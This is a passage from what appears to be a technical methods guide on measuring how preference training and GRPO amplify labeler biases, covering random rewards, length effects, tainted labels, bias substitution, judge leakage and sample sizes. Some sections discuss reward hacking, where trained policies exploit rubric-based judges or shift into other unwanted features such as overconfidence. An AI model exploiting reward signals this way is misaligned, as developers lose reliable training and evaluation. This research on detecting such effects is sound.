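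GRPO can amplify a reward model's accidental preferences because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when a reward model has learned almost nothing and scores answers nearly equally. Rewarding each answer by a separate coin toss avoids these preferences, but that run no longer tests the reward model. Even these random rewards can change a policy's behavior considerably.

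### Drift without a labeler

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards gave little benefit to Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse.

Training with random rewards also raised the share of the model's answers containing Python code from 65% to as much as 95.6%, although the model had no way to run code. This increase of about 2.5 in log-odds is as large as the invented labeler's bias would cause at a $\beta$ of 0.16. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that a labeler strongly preferred code, even though the experiment had no labeler.

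This drift is puzzling because GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group, so a random reward is as likely to push an answer down as up. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, which removes the incentive for large updates. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the policy gives a word a probability of 0.9. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase, but it stops decreases once the probability has fallen to 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely words more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Without clipping, their runs did not reproduce the rise in code within 650 steps, but the outcome varied greatly between random seeds.

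Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They find that clipping makes the policy more deterministic but provides no useful learning signal, and that a more deterministic policy isn't necessarily more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that stronger models gain more easily because they write fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and evaluation and found that random rewards could reduce reasoning performance.

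Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems on a newer benchmark. When the Qwen model was trained on freshly generated arithmetic, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Random rewards may therefore have helped it retrieve memorized answers.

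Part of the apparent gain came from a poor measurement of the start policy. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed formatting around each question, substantially lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the later improvement came from the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. The trained models in those papers should at least beat a well-prompted start model. The rate of lists may also depend on the template, so an experimenter should measure the start policy under more than one reasonable prompt format.

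These disputes mostly concern accuracy. Whatever its cause, the rise in code is still a warning about habits. Later experiments show that the effects of random rewards also depend on the prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model. With 100 math prompts, its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and instruction following declined by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved with a narrow set of math prompts and gained little or got worse with a broad one. The narrow sets also repeated each prompt far more often, so breadth may not be the only cause. But the experiments show that drift measured on one set of prompts can't be subtracted from a run on another.

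### Two learners and the same answers

A model trains on its own answers during reinforcement learning, so two runs with different starting policies usually also differ in their training data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the two differences by training two learners on the same recorded answers, called shared rollouts.

The experiment used two saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a more carefully selected mixture. Each version wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the answers received random rewards. Both versions were then trained on each set of answers, with identical rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates.

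With the earlier version's answers, the earlier learner gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later learner gained 4.5. With the later version's answers, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Both learners received rewards for the same wrong answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain why the later learner gained more. The problems were also synthetic, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

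The difference in average gains is partly a matter of scale, because the learners started from accuracies of 2.5% and 13.5%. In log-odds, their average accuracies rose by nearly the same amount with the later version's answers, 0.80 and 0.87. The best runs differed more clearly. With the earlier version's answers, the later learner finished as high as 80.0%, while the earlier learner never finished above 9.5%.

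Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy rose in some runs from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The random-reward arm should therefore use exactly the same prompts as the biased-labeler arm, including the instructions.

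For a feature such as lists, the shared-rollout design requires only a different measurement at the end. If one learner comes to use more lists than another after training on the same answers and rewards, the difference is due to the learner. Because the answers are fixed, the design leaves out any feedback between the policy's new behavior and its later training data.

### Length effects in the loss

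The loss function can change answer length by itself, which matters because many labelers favor long answers and because lists may be longer or shorter than prose. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces one such effect to a division in GRPO. The standard loss averages over the tokens in an answer before it averages over the answers, so an answer with advantage $A$ and $T$ tokens contributes

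$$\frac{A}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

to the update, leaving out clipping. Two correct answers of 100 and 400 tokens may have the same advantage, but the short one receives four times the weight. Of two wrong answers with those lengths, the short one receives four times the penalty. The loss therefore encourages short correct answers and long wrong ones. Many open implementations of PPO divide by length in a similar way.

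Whether answers get shorter or longer overall depends on how often the policy succeeds. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), high accuracy leads to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones. The two effects are roughly balanced in GRPO but not in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports pressure towards shorter outputs in a vision system. Short outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage early in training, so dividing by length pushed the system to report fewer objects.

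Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation can also lengthen answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) isolated the cause in the arithmetic game Countdown by training one model only on positive advantages and another only on negative ones. The positive-only run resembled training without the division, and the negative-only run showed the early rise in length. Comparing runs this way takes little compute and helps locate the part of an algorithm that causes drift.

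Changing how the loss is averaged doesn't necessarily make it neutral. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) considers averaging over all the tokens in a group at once, which gives successful answers more total weight if they are longer than the unsuccessful ones. Averaging within each answer removes this imbalance but gives every answer equal weight, however many tokens it has. An unbiased-labeler arm controls for much of this, but a labeler bias changes which answers succeed, so it may also change the drift. If length is the feature under study, the experimenter should repeat both arms with a loss that divides by a fixed constant instead of each answer's length, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does.

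DPO has a different problem because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the learned reward difference is inflated when the chosen answer is long and shrunk when it is short. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise argues that choosing the short answer makes the long one less likely without making short answers more likely. If this asymmetry is real, DPO on random labels should lengthen answers, because the pairs in which the short answer wins would not fully offset those in which the long one wins. Park and colleagues instead link DPO's length exploitation to the policy's behavior on answers unlike the training data.

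Experimenters sometimes try to remove length effects by matching the lengths of the two answers in each pair. This can fail because the answers still differ in style, a problem unrelated to the loss. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), DPO on 240 pairs cut the median answer to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Retraining on 90 pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 30 characters still made the answers much too short. The chosen answers were more colloquial, and the model tends to write briefly when it writes colloquially.

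### When the better answers have the feature

Such a link between a feature and something the labeler rewards can produce a large shift even if the labeler dislikes the feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee studied a start policy whose answers tended to be better when they contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the best and worst as a preference pair.

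When two answers had similar content but only one used the keyword, the judge preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time, a bias of −1.35 in log-odds. But in the preference data, 41.21% of pairs had the keyword only in the chosen answer and 0.12% had it only in the rejected one, a label tilt of about +5.8. Human labelers produced a similar pattern, with 36.05% and 1.31%.

PPO and DPO both raised the keyword rate from 0.194 to 1.00, while best-of-16 sampling raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. Anyone looking only at the labels and the policy would probably have concluded that the judge strongly favored the word.

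The link between keyword and quality can affect the policy in two ways. First, the reward model can learn to reward the keyword itself. The reward model trained on these labels scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content, contrary to the judge's own preference. Second, even if the reward model learns no such preference, optimization can select good answers that happen to contain the keyword. Hahm and colleagues used further runs to separate these two effects.

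The first comparison replaced the reward model with four outside ones. On pairs with similar content, these models scored the keyword version higher only 13–30% of the time. The keyword rate still rose under best-of-N sampling, because the starting policy's keyword answers were better and earned higher rewards. The rate could therefore rise without a reward model that favors the keyword.

Other runs weakened the link between keywords and answer quality. Best-of-16 raised the rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when keyword answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. These runs are strong evidence that the link caused the increase, because the judge stayed the same.

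Next, they trained reward models on the tainted labels and used those reward models to train two clean models, whose answers had shown no link between keyword and quality. PPO raised the keyword rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The labels could therefore pass a preference on to a model that started without that link.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the other runs. The researchers measured the clean models at the checkpoint with the highest win rate, and the keyword rate tended to rise with the win rate, so this choice probably favored a high keyword rate. The Llama increase is also slightly less than two standard errors if it was measured on the usual 500 evaluation prompts. The comparison is with the start models, so it doesn't show what PPO on untainted labels would have done to those models.

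A final set of runs varied the share of tainted pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset, using 0%, 3% and 5%. Under best-of-N sampling, the keyword rate rose at 5%, about as much as with the original tainted dataset. The effect of the tainted pairs depends on both their share and how many other pairs contain the keyword. If few do, the tainted pairs supply most of what the reward model can learn about the keyword, even at 5% of the dataset.

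### Crossing start policies with labels

Four of these results form a two-by-two table:

| Start policy | Reward model trained on tainted labels | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword answers are better | 20% to 60%, best-of-16 | Rises, best-of-N |
| No link between keyword and quality | 10.0% to 21.4% and 11.0% to 15.0%, PPO | 15.6% to 13.4% and 17.6% to 14.8%, from best-of-4 to best-of-16 |

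The table's rows differ in the kind of start policy, and its columns differ in the source of the reward. The rate rises in the three cells that have a link in the start policy, tainted labels, or both, and falls slightly in the cell with neither. Either cause alone is apparently enough to raise the rate, but the table can't show which is stronger, because one cell uses PPO and the others use best-of-N. A new experiment should use the same optimizer and the same amount of optimization in all four cells.

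With a planted labeler, the calculation is simple. Suppose that one start policy's list answers are half a point better than its other answers, while the second policy's are no better or worse. Both start at 20%, and $\beta = 1$. If the reward model learns quality and the planted bias correctly, the rates after training are:

| Start policy | Unbiased labeler | Biased labeler, $b = 0.405$ |
|---|---|---|
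| List answers half a point better | 29.2% | 38.2% |
| List answers equally good | 20.0% | 27.3% |

The bias adds 0.405 to the log-odds in both rows, and the link with quality adds 0.5 in both columns. In percentage points, the effect of the bias is 9.0 for the first policy and 7.3 for the second, but this difference comes only from the scale. An experimenter should therefore look for an interaction between policy and labels in log-odds.

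When better answers also tend to contain lists, a real reward model may learn to reward the lists themselves. Labels on the first policy's answers could therefore produce a reward model that favors lists even if the labeler is unbiased. To isolate this effect, the experimenter tests every combination of three factors: which policy wrote the labeled answers, whether the labeler was biased, and which policy trains on the resulting reward. With two options for each factor, this takes eight training runs without repeats.

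If the second policy adopts lists when it trains on unbiased labels of the first policy's answers, but not when it trains on unbiased labels of its own answers, the preference must have come through the reward model. If the first policy adopts lists even under a reward learned from the second policy's answers, the likely cause is its own link between lists and quality. A biased labeler should raise the rate of lists in every combination of policy and labeled answers, provided that the labeled answers contain enough mixed pairs and the policy sometimes writes lists.

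### When compute is short

Few projects can afford every arm, and most claims need only some of them. The start policy requires no training, so the table leaves it out except where a claim depends on it:

| Claim | Arms that suffice | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The planted bias changed this policy | Biased and unbiased labelers | Whether another policy would respond similarly |
| A larger bias causes a larger shift | Unbiased labeler and at least three doses | Whether the pattern continues beyond those doses |
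| Preference training adds to what the chosen answers teach | Biased labeler and imitation baseline | Whether the reward model or the optimizer added it |
| The feature drifts without informative labels | Start policy and several random-label runs | Which part of the training causes the drift |
| The feature spreads because better answers have it | Unbiased labeler on start policies with and without the link | How much a labeler bias would add |
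| The bias affects more than one model | Biased and unbiased labelers on two start policies | Whether the result holds for other model families |

Random labels are a poor substitute for the unbiased labeler in the first row because they remove the labeler's preference for quality along with the bias. A researcher comparing the runs would then attribute any link between lists and quality to the bias.

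If the budget allows only two training runs with a formula labeler, biases of $+b$ and $-b$ are usually better than $+b$ and zero. If each run's log-odds vary by chance with standard deviation $s$, the difference between the biased and unbiased runs estimates $b/\beta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Half the difference between the two oppositely biased runs estimates the same quantity with a standard error of $s/\sqrt{2}$, which is half as large. The design with an unbiased run would need four times as many runs to match this precision. The advantage depends on the two biases having equal and opposite effects, which may not hold for a prompted judge, so an unbiased run is safer in that case.

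## Measuring how the trained policy changed

After training the arms, the experimenter must measure how often each resulting policy uses the feature. Measurements of the reward model can't substitute for this. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated with policy quality at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Some reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

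### Drawing the answers

Every arm, including the start policy, should answer the same prompts, and none of these prompts should have appeared in training, because a policy may repeat what earned a reward before on a familiar prompt. The test should include two sets of new prompts, one from the same source as the training prompts and one from elsewhere. If lists become more common only on the first set, the policy has learned a narrower habit than if they do so on both. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of rewards based on checklists, graded the policy on prompts from outside the training distribution every 20 steps, which also made it possible to see when a change began.

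The system prompt, chat template, length limit and temperature should be the same for every arm. A tight length limit can still create a false difference between arms. An answer cut off before its list begins counts as having no list, and this happens more often in an arm that has learned to write long introductions.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers less random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this to reduce noise in the results, because it changes the behavior under study and can even increase the variance between prompts. Suppose the invented policy chooses between a list and prose with its first word. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable word, so its rate of lists would be 0% both before and after training, and the rise from 20% to 27.3% would not show up. A policy that went from 45% to 55% would seem to go from 0%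 to 100%.

### Rates and log-odds

For each arm, the experimenter counts the answers that have the feature, using the same detector as for the labels. The difference in rates between arms is the change users would notice, and the difference in log-odds can be compared with the label tilt.

However, pooling prompts distorts the log-odds. Suppose the hypothetical start policy writes lists 38% of the time on half of the prompts and 2% of the time on the other half. A bias that adds 0.405 to the log-odds on every prompt raises these rates to 47.9% and 3.0%, so the overall rate rises from 20% to 25.4%. The log-odds of the two overall rates differ by only 0.31. An experimenter who compared this difference with the label tilt would wrongly conclude that almost a quarter of the bias was lost in training.

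To avoid this, one can draw several answers per prompt from the start policy, group the prompts by how often those answers contain lists, and compute the change in log-odds within each group. The start policy's rate in each group should be measured on new answers, because some prompts land in the lowest group by chance, and their rates would seem to rise on a second draw even if the policy had not changed.

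### Comparing arms at the same KL divergence

Training can move two arms different distances from the start policy for reasons unrelated to the planted bias. Two reward models trained on different labels rarely have the same scale, and a larger scale acts like a smaller $\beta$. The training algorithm also affects the distance. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), PPO held the KL divergence from the start policy at about 0.43, while GRPO ended at 2.1 times that distance with the same reward model. If lists were more common after GRPO, the extra distance alone might explain the increase.

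As Lambert explains, the experimenter can estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the log-ratio of each answer's probability after training to its probability before. This works only if the answers are sampled from the trained policy's unmodified distribution, at temperature 1. Developers sometimes report KL per token and sometimes per answer, so the experimenter also has to check that all arms use the same convention.

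The experimenter saves checkpoints throughout training, measures the feature and the KL divergence at each, and compares the arms at a divergence they all reached. Alternatively, the experimenter can train each arm with several values of $\beta$, as *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) does to map the reward each method obtains at each divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) similarly compares a new algorithm with PPO, finds nearly the same curve for both, and attributes most of the remaining differences to noise.

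A whole curve is also more informative than one point because features change at different rates. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), DPO-style training relies more on simple features such as length when the model or the KL budget is small.

Matching on KL confounds the comparison when the planted bias itself accounts for much of the divergence. In the invented example at $\beta = 1$, raising the share of lists from 20% to 27.3% takes only 0.015 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), so matching hardly affects the comparison. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rise to 93.5% takes 1.28 nats. To reach the same divergence, the unbiased arm would need further optimization for quality, so the arms would differ in quality optimization as well as in the planted bias. The experimenter should therefore report the comparison at equal $\beta$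 as well as at equal KL.

A policy's behavior can change a lot even when its KL divergence from the start policy is small. A policy 0.43 nats from the invented start policy could write lists in anywhere from none to about 63% of its answers. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior while adding little KL divergence, and that a change unrelated to the reward can increase KL without any benefit.

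Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different kinds of optimizer. Best-of-N has a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 nats at $N = 16$, and in their experiments it improved the gold score at a much lower divergence than PPO did. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy reward. An experimenter who wants to know whether PPO or best-of-N amplifies a bias more could therefore compare them at equal proxy reward, provided that both use the same reward model.

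### Why one feature is not enough

A policy that learns to write more lists may also write longer answers, use more headings and hedge less. An experimenter who measures only lists will miss these changes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues study the same problem in the opposite case, when a developer removes a bias from a reward.

They describe a reward's dependence on features by its linear reliance, which is the set of coefficients in the best linear prediction of the reward $r$ from the feature scores $\Phi$:

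$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

The averages depend on the collection of prompts and answers, so a reward's reliance on a feature such as length can differ between collections. Developers usually check a reward model on a fixed dataset (the audit distribution), but training depends on the answers that the policy writes (the policy-induced distribution). A developer who wants to remove a length bias can subtract the length score times its coefficient from every reward. This makes the reliance on length exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged on the audit data, but not necessarily on the policy's own answers.

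The proof that an audit can't detect this uses an idealized case with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and real quality. The learned reward is the sum of the three, although only quality matters. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so the correction removes length and leaves the other two. If the start policy's feature scores follow a bell curve with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, optimizing a reward with weights $c$ shifts their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length changes the weights from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$, so the trained policy's averages change by

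$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, \text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

with both covariances taken over the start policy's answers. The old reward for length had also pushed on everything that accompanied length, and the correction takes that push away. Lamparth and colleagues choose four start policies that lead to four different outcomes, shown here for $\beta = 1$:

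| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit data are the same in every row, so no score computed from the audit data can show whether the bias was removed or moved elsewhere, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

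"Substitution" here means any change in another irrelevant feature, including the fall in confidence in the third row. If the covariance between confidence and length had the opposite sign, confidence would rise, so the proof also covers what most people would call relocation.

The result depends on the audit answers not coming from the start policy. If they do come from it and $\beta$ is known, one can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the optimal policy's averages without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favors answers that the start policy rarely writes.

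Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring quality and all the relevant features in the policies' own answers, before and after the correction, is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes, but it is still useful as a statement of what to measure. Planting a bias works the same way in reverse. Under weak optimization, a bonus $b$ for lists shifts any other feature by $b/\beta$ times its covariance with lists in the starting policy's answers.

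### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from each reward for every 100 tokens in the answer, and ran four random seeds for each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8. To measure confidence, they asked each policy to answer trivia questions and state the probability that its answer was right.

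| Measure | Start policy | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

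The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became much worse at open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. The runs without a penalty kept the start policy's confidence and accuracy, so GRPO alone doesn't explain the decline. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, showed no clear trend.

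Lamparth and colleagues suggest that optimization moved from length to confidence, because reward models tend to favor confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. The experiment supports only part of this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of this came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favored confidence in the policy's own answers, or count refusals. They also compared the policies after 600 steps rather than at equal KL, so the penalized policies may have changed more overall.

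A second experiment shows how the choice of statistic can conceal a length bias. Huang and colleagues published a correction that removes the relationship between reward and length across a whole dataset. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. A linear-probe correction from *One Bias After Another* moved the correlation within prompts toward zero for all five models.

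Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training. For five, quality fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, there was evidence that the trained policy had improved, but the developers had not measured enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen had no suitable measurement of the policy's quality. None of the 30 evaluations measured the trained policy's confidence.

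### Choosing which features to track

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These features are connected in unexpected ways. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding short answers might therefore encourage agreement. Headings, bold text and correctness are also worth tracking when the planted bias concerns lists.

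Looking inside the model can suggest further candidates. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the internal activity of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They froze the models and trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken these features at one layer, using SimPO, a variant of DPO without a start policy in its loss.

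Among the features active at each token, the adapter raised the share concerned with style and formatting by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger. It lowered the share concerned with ideas such as honesty and safety by 44% and 54%. To see which changes mattered for the objective, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the changes by category. In the smaller model, removing the changes to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing those to honesty and safety features raised it only to 2.63. The difference was smaller in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the honesty and safety changes.

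This is good evidence that the adapter lowered its loss mainly through style, but weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, because the adapter badly damaged both models. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on grade-school math fell from 75.7% to zero. A change in an internal feature also doesn't show that the answers changed. An experimenter should use such results to decide what to measure in the text, and then count how often it appears.

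### When the judge shares the bias

A short program is the best way to measure lists, length or the use of a keyword. It costs little to run, and its errors don't depend on a preference for some answers over others. Sycophancy, vagueness and overall quality are harder to count, so experimenters usually have a model judge score them. If the same model labeled the training pairs, the policy was trained toward that model's preferences, and a learned bias toward lists will show up as an improvement in quality.

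Choosing a different but related model may not solve this. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each pair of teachers, their leakage score compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than the 50% average.

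For Mistral 7B students, the favoritism score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. When other models from the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 series judged the same students, the score was lower, at 8.9%. With older models from the two families as judges, it was 2.8%.

Those students had copied whole answers from their teachers. In a condition closer to preference training, the large models only labeled pairs of answers that the student had written, and the student, trained on those labels with DPO, scored 5.2%. Chance may account for much of this small score, since students that saw a few of the teacher's answers in their prompt, without any training, scored −2.7%.

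The leakage comes from style and format, which are the features that matter in a list experiment. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage score between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the format lowered it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a text doesn't guard against leakage. Questions with a definite answer, such as math problems, showed the least leakage.

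A judge can also apply the same criteria that were used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained on rewards from a written rubric. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the base model on 85.8% of prompts, but a panel of similar judges without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. An independent evaluation therefore needs new instructions as well as a new judge.

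*Rubric Dropout* graded every answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracked the gap between their scores. A growing gap is a useful warning, but a stable gap proves little because judges from different families may both give higher scores to lists.

Human raters are most valuable where the measurement depends on taste, such as whether an answer seems flattering or whether a list makes it easier to read. They are also useful when the experiment planted the bias in the labeler, because their preferences don't depend on that bias. If the original labels came from people, new raters from the same population may share the original labelers' preferences, so quality scores should also include questions with known answers.

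Human reviewers should also check a sample of the feature scores from every arm. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10% of answers with lists and 10% of those without. A true rise from 20% to 27.3% would then be measured as a rise from 26% to 31.8%. If the error rate differs between arms, perhaps because one policy writes unusual lists, the scores can show a shift that never happened.

### How many prompts

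A measured rate $p$ from $n$ independent prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two arms with different prompts, the variances add. The number of prompts per arm needed to detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 20% to the imitation benchmark of 23.2% takes about 2,600 prompts per arm. With 500 per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so the rise is 1.2 standard errors and the experiment would fail to detect it about three times in four. Detecting the rise to 27.3% takes about 530 prompts per arm.

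An experimenter who finds no significant change should report the confidence interval. With 500 prompts per arm, the interval extends about five points either way, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true rise well above the imitation benchmark.

Using the same prompts in every arm reduces some of this effort. Miller recommends subtracting the two arms' scores on each prompt and computing the standard error from the differences, so that variation between prompts largely cancels. He also recommends drawing several answers per prompt and averaging their scores. For the hypothetical policy with rates of 38% and 2%, detecting the rise from 20% to 25.4% takes about 930 prompts per arm without pairing and 710 with it. Pairing with four answers per prompt takes about 180 prompts per arm. That is still roughly 730 answers, so repeated sampling helps when prompts are scarce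 but doesn't reduce the amount of text to generate.

Several answers to one prompt are not independent observations, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small, by about a fifth in this example. Miller describes clustered standard errors, which correct for this. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

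For a few features, researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading the policy's probabilities directly. If each answer ends with a signature, for example, the probabilities of the possible first names at that position give more information than a single sampled name.

Tracking many features creates false alarms. With 20 features and no real changes, one will on average appear significant at the 5% level. The experimenter should name the main feature in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the rest, such as 0.25% each if there are 20 of them.

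### How many training runs

The training run is the unit of replication, because a claim about the labeler's bias is about what such training generally does. Testing one trained policy on more prompts measures it more precisely but doesn't show whether training again would produce a similar policy.

Suppose the true rate of lists varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of three points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, no matter how many prompts are used per run. To detect a difference of 3.2 points with 80% power, the experimenter would need about 15 runs per arm. Going from 500 to 2,000 prompts per run would only reduce the standard deviation of the measured rates from about 3.5 to 3.1 points.

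The length-penalty experiment shows how large this variation can be. With 1,000 trivia questions, one policy's accuracy is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. At $\lambda = 8$, Lamparth and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.41 with an interval from 0.29 to 0.52, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the runs. They used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random and then draws answers within each run. Resampling at both levels is right, but with only four runs it tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A conventional t-interval for the same spread would be nearly twice as wide and would include 0.56, the accuracy without a penalty, so the fall in accuracy is less certain than the published interval suggests.

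Each run with a new random seed should also repeat every step whose randomness could affect the conclusion. All twelve of those runs used one reward model, so they can't show how another reward model would respond to the penalty. If ten policies were trained against one reward model, any accidental preference it had for lists would be reproduced in all ten. The experimenter has to draw new labels and train a new reward model for each run, as with the random-label arm.

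## Separating amplification from copying

An experimenter who has measured a preference in the labels, the reward model and the policy can look for the stage at which it grew. The experimenter can put all three measurements on the same scale, or compare the trained policy with an imitation baseline. Two other tests require new arms: varying the strength of optimization while the labels stay fixed, and varying the dose while the optimization stays fixed. Each of these four tests can mislead when used alone.

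### Three measurements on one scale

A new hypothetical run uses the invented start policy, which writes lists in 20% of its answers, and the invented labeler, who picks the list in 60% of mixed pairs. At $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy writes lists in 65% of its answers. The reward model, tested on the same mixed pairs as the labeler, favors lists as strongly as a labeler who picks them 70% of the time.

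The three percentages measure different things, so the experimenter converts them to log-odds. The label tilt is 0.41 and the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The policy's log-odds of writing a list rose from −1.39 to 0.62, a shift of 2.01. An exact optimizer would shift them by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Multiplying the observed shift by $\beta$ therefore gives the reward gap that would explain it, 1.00.

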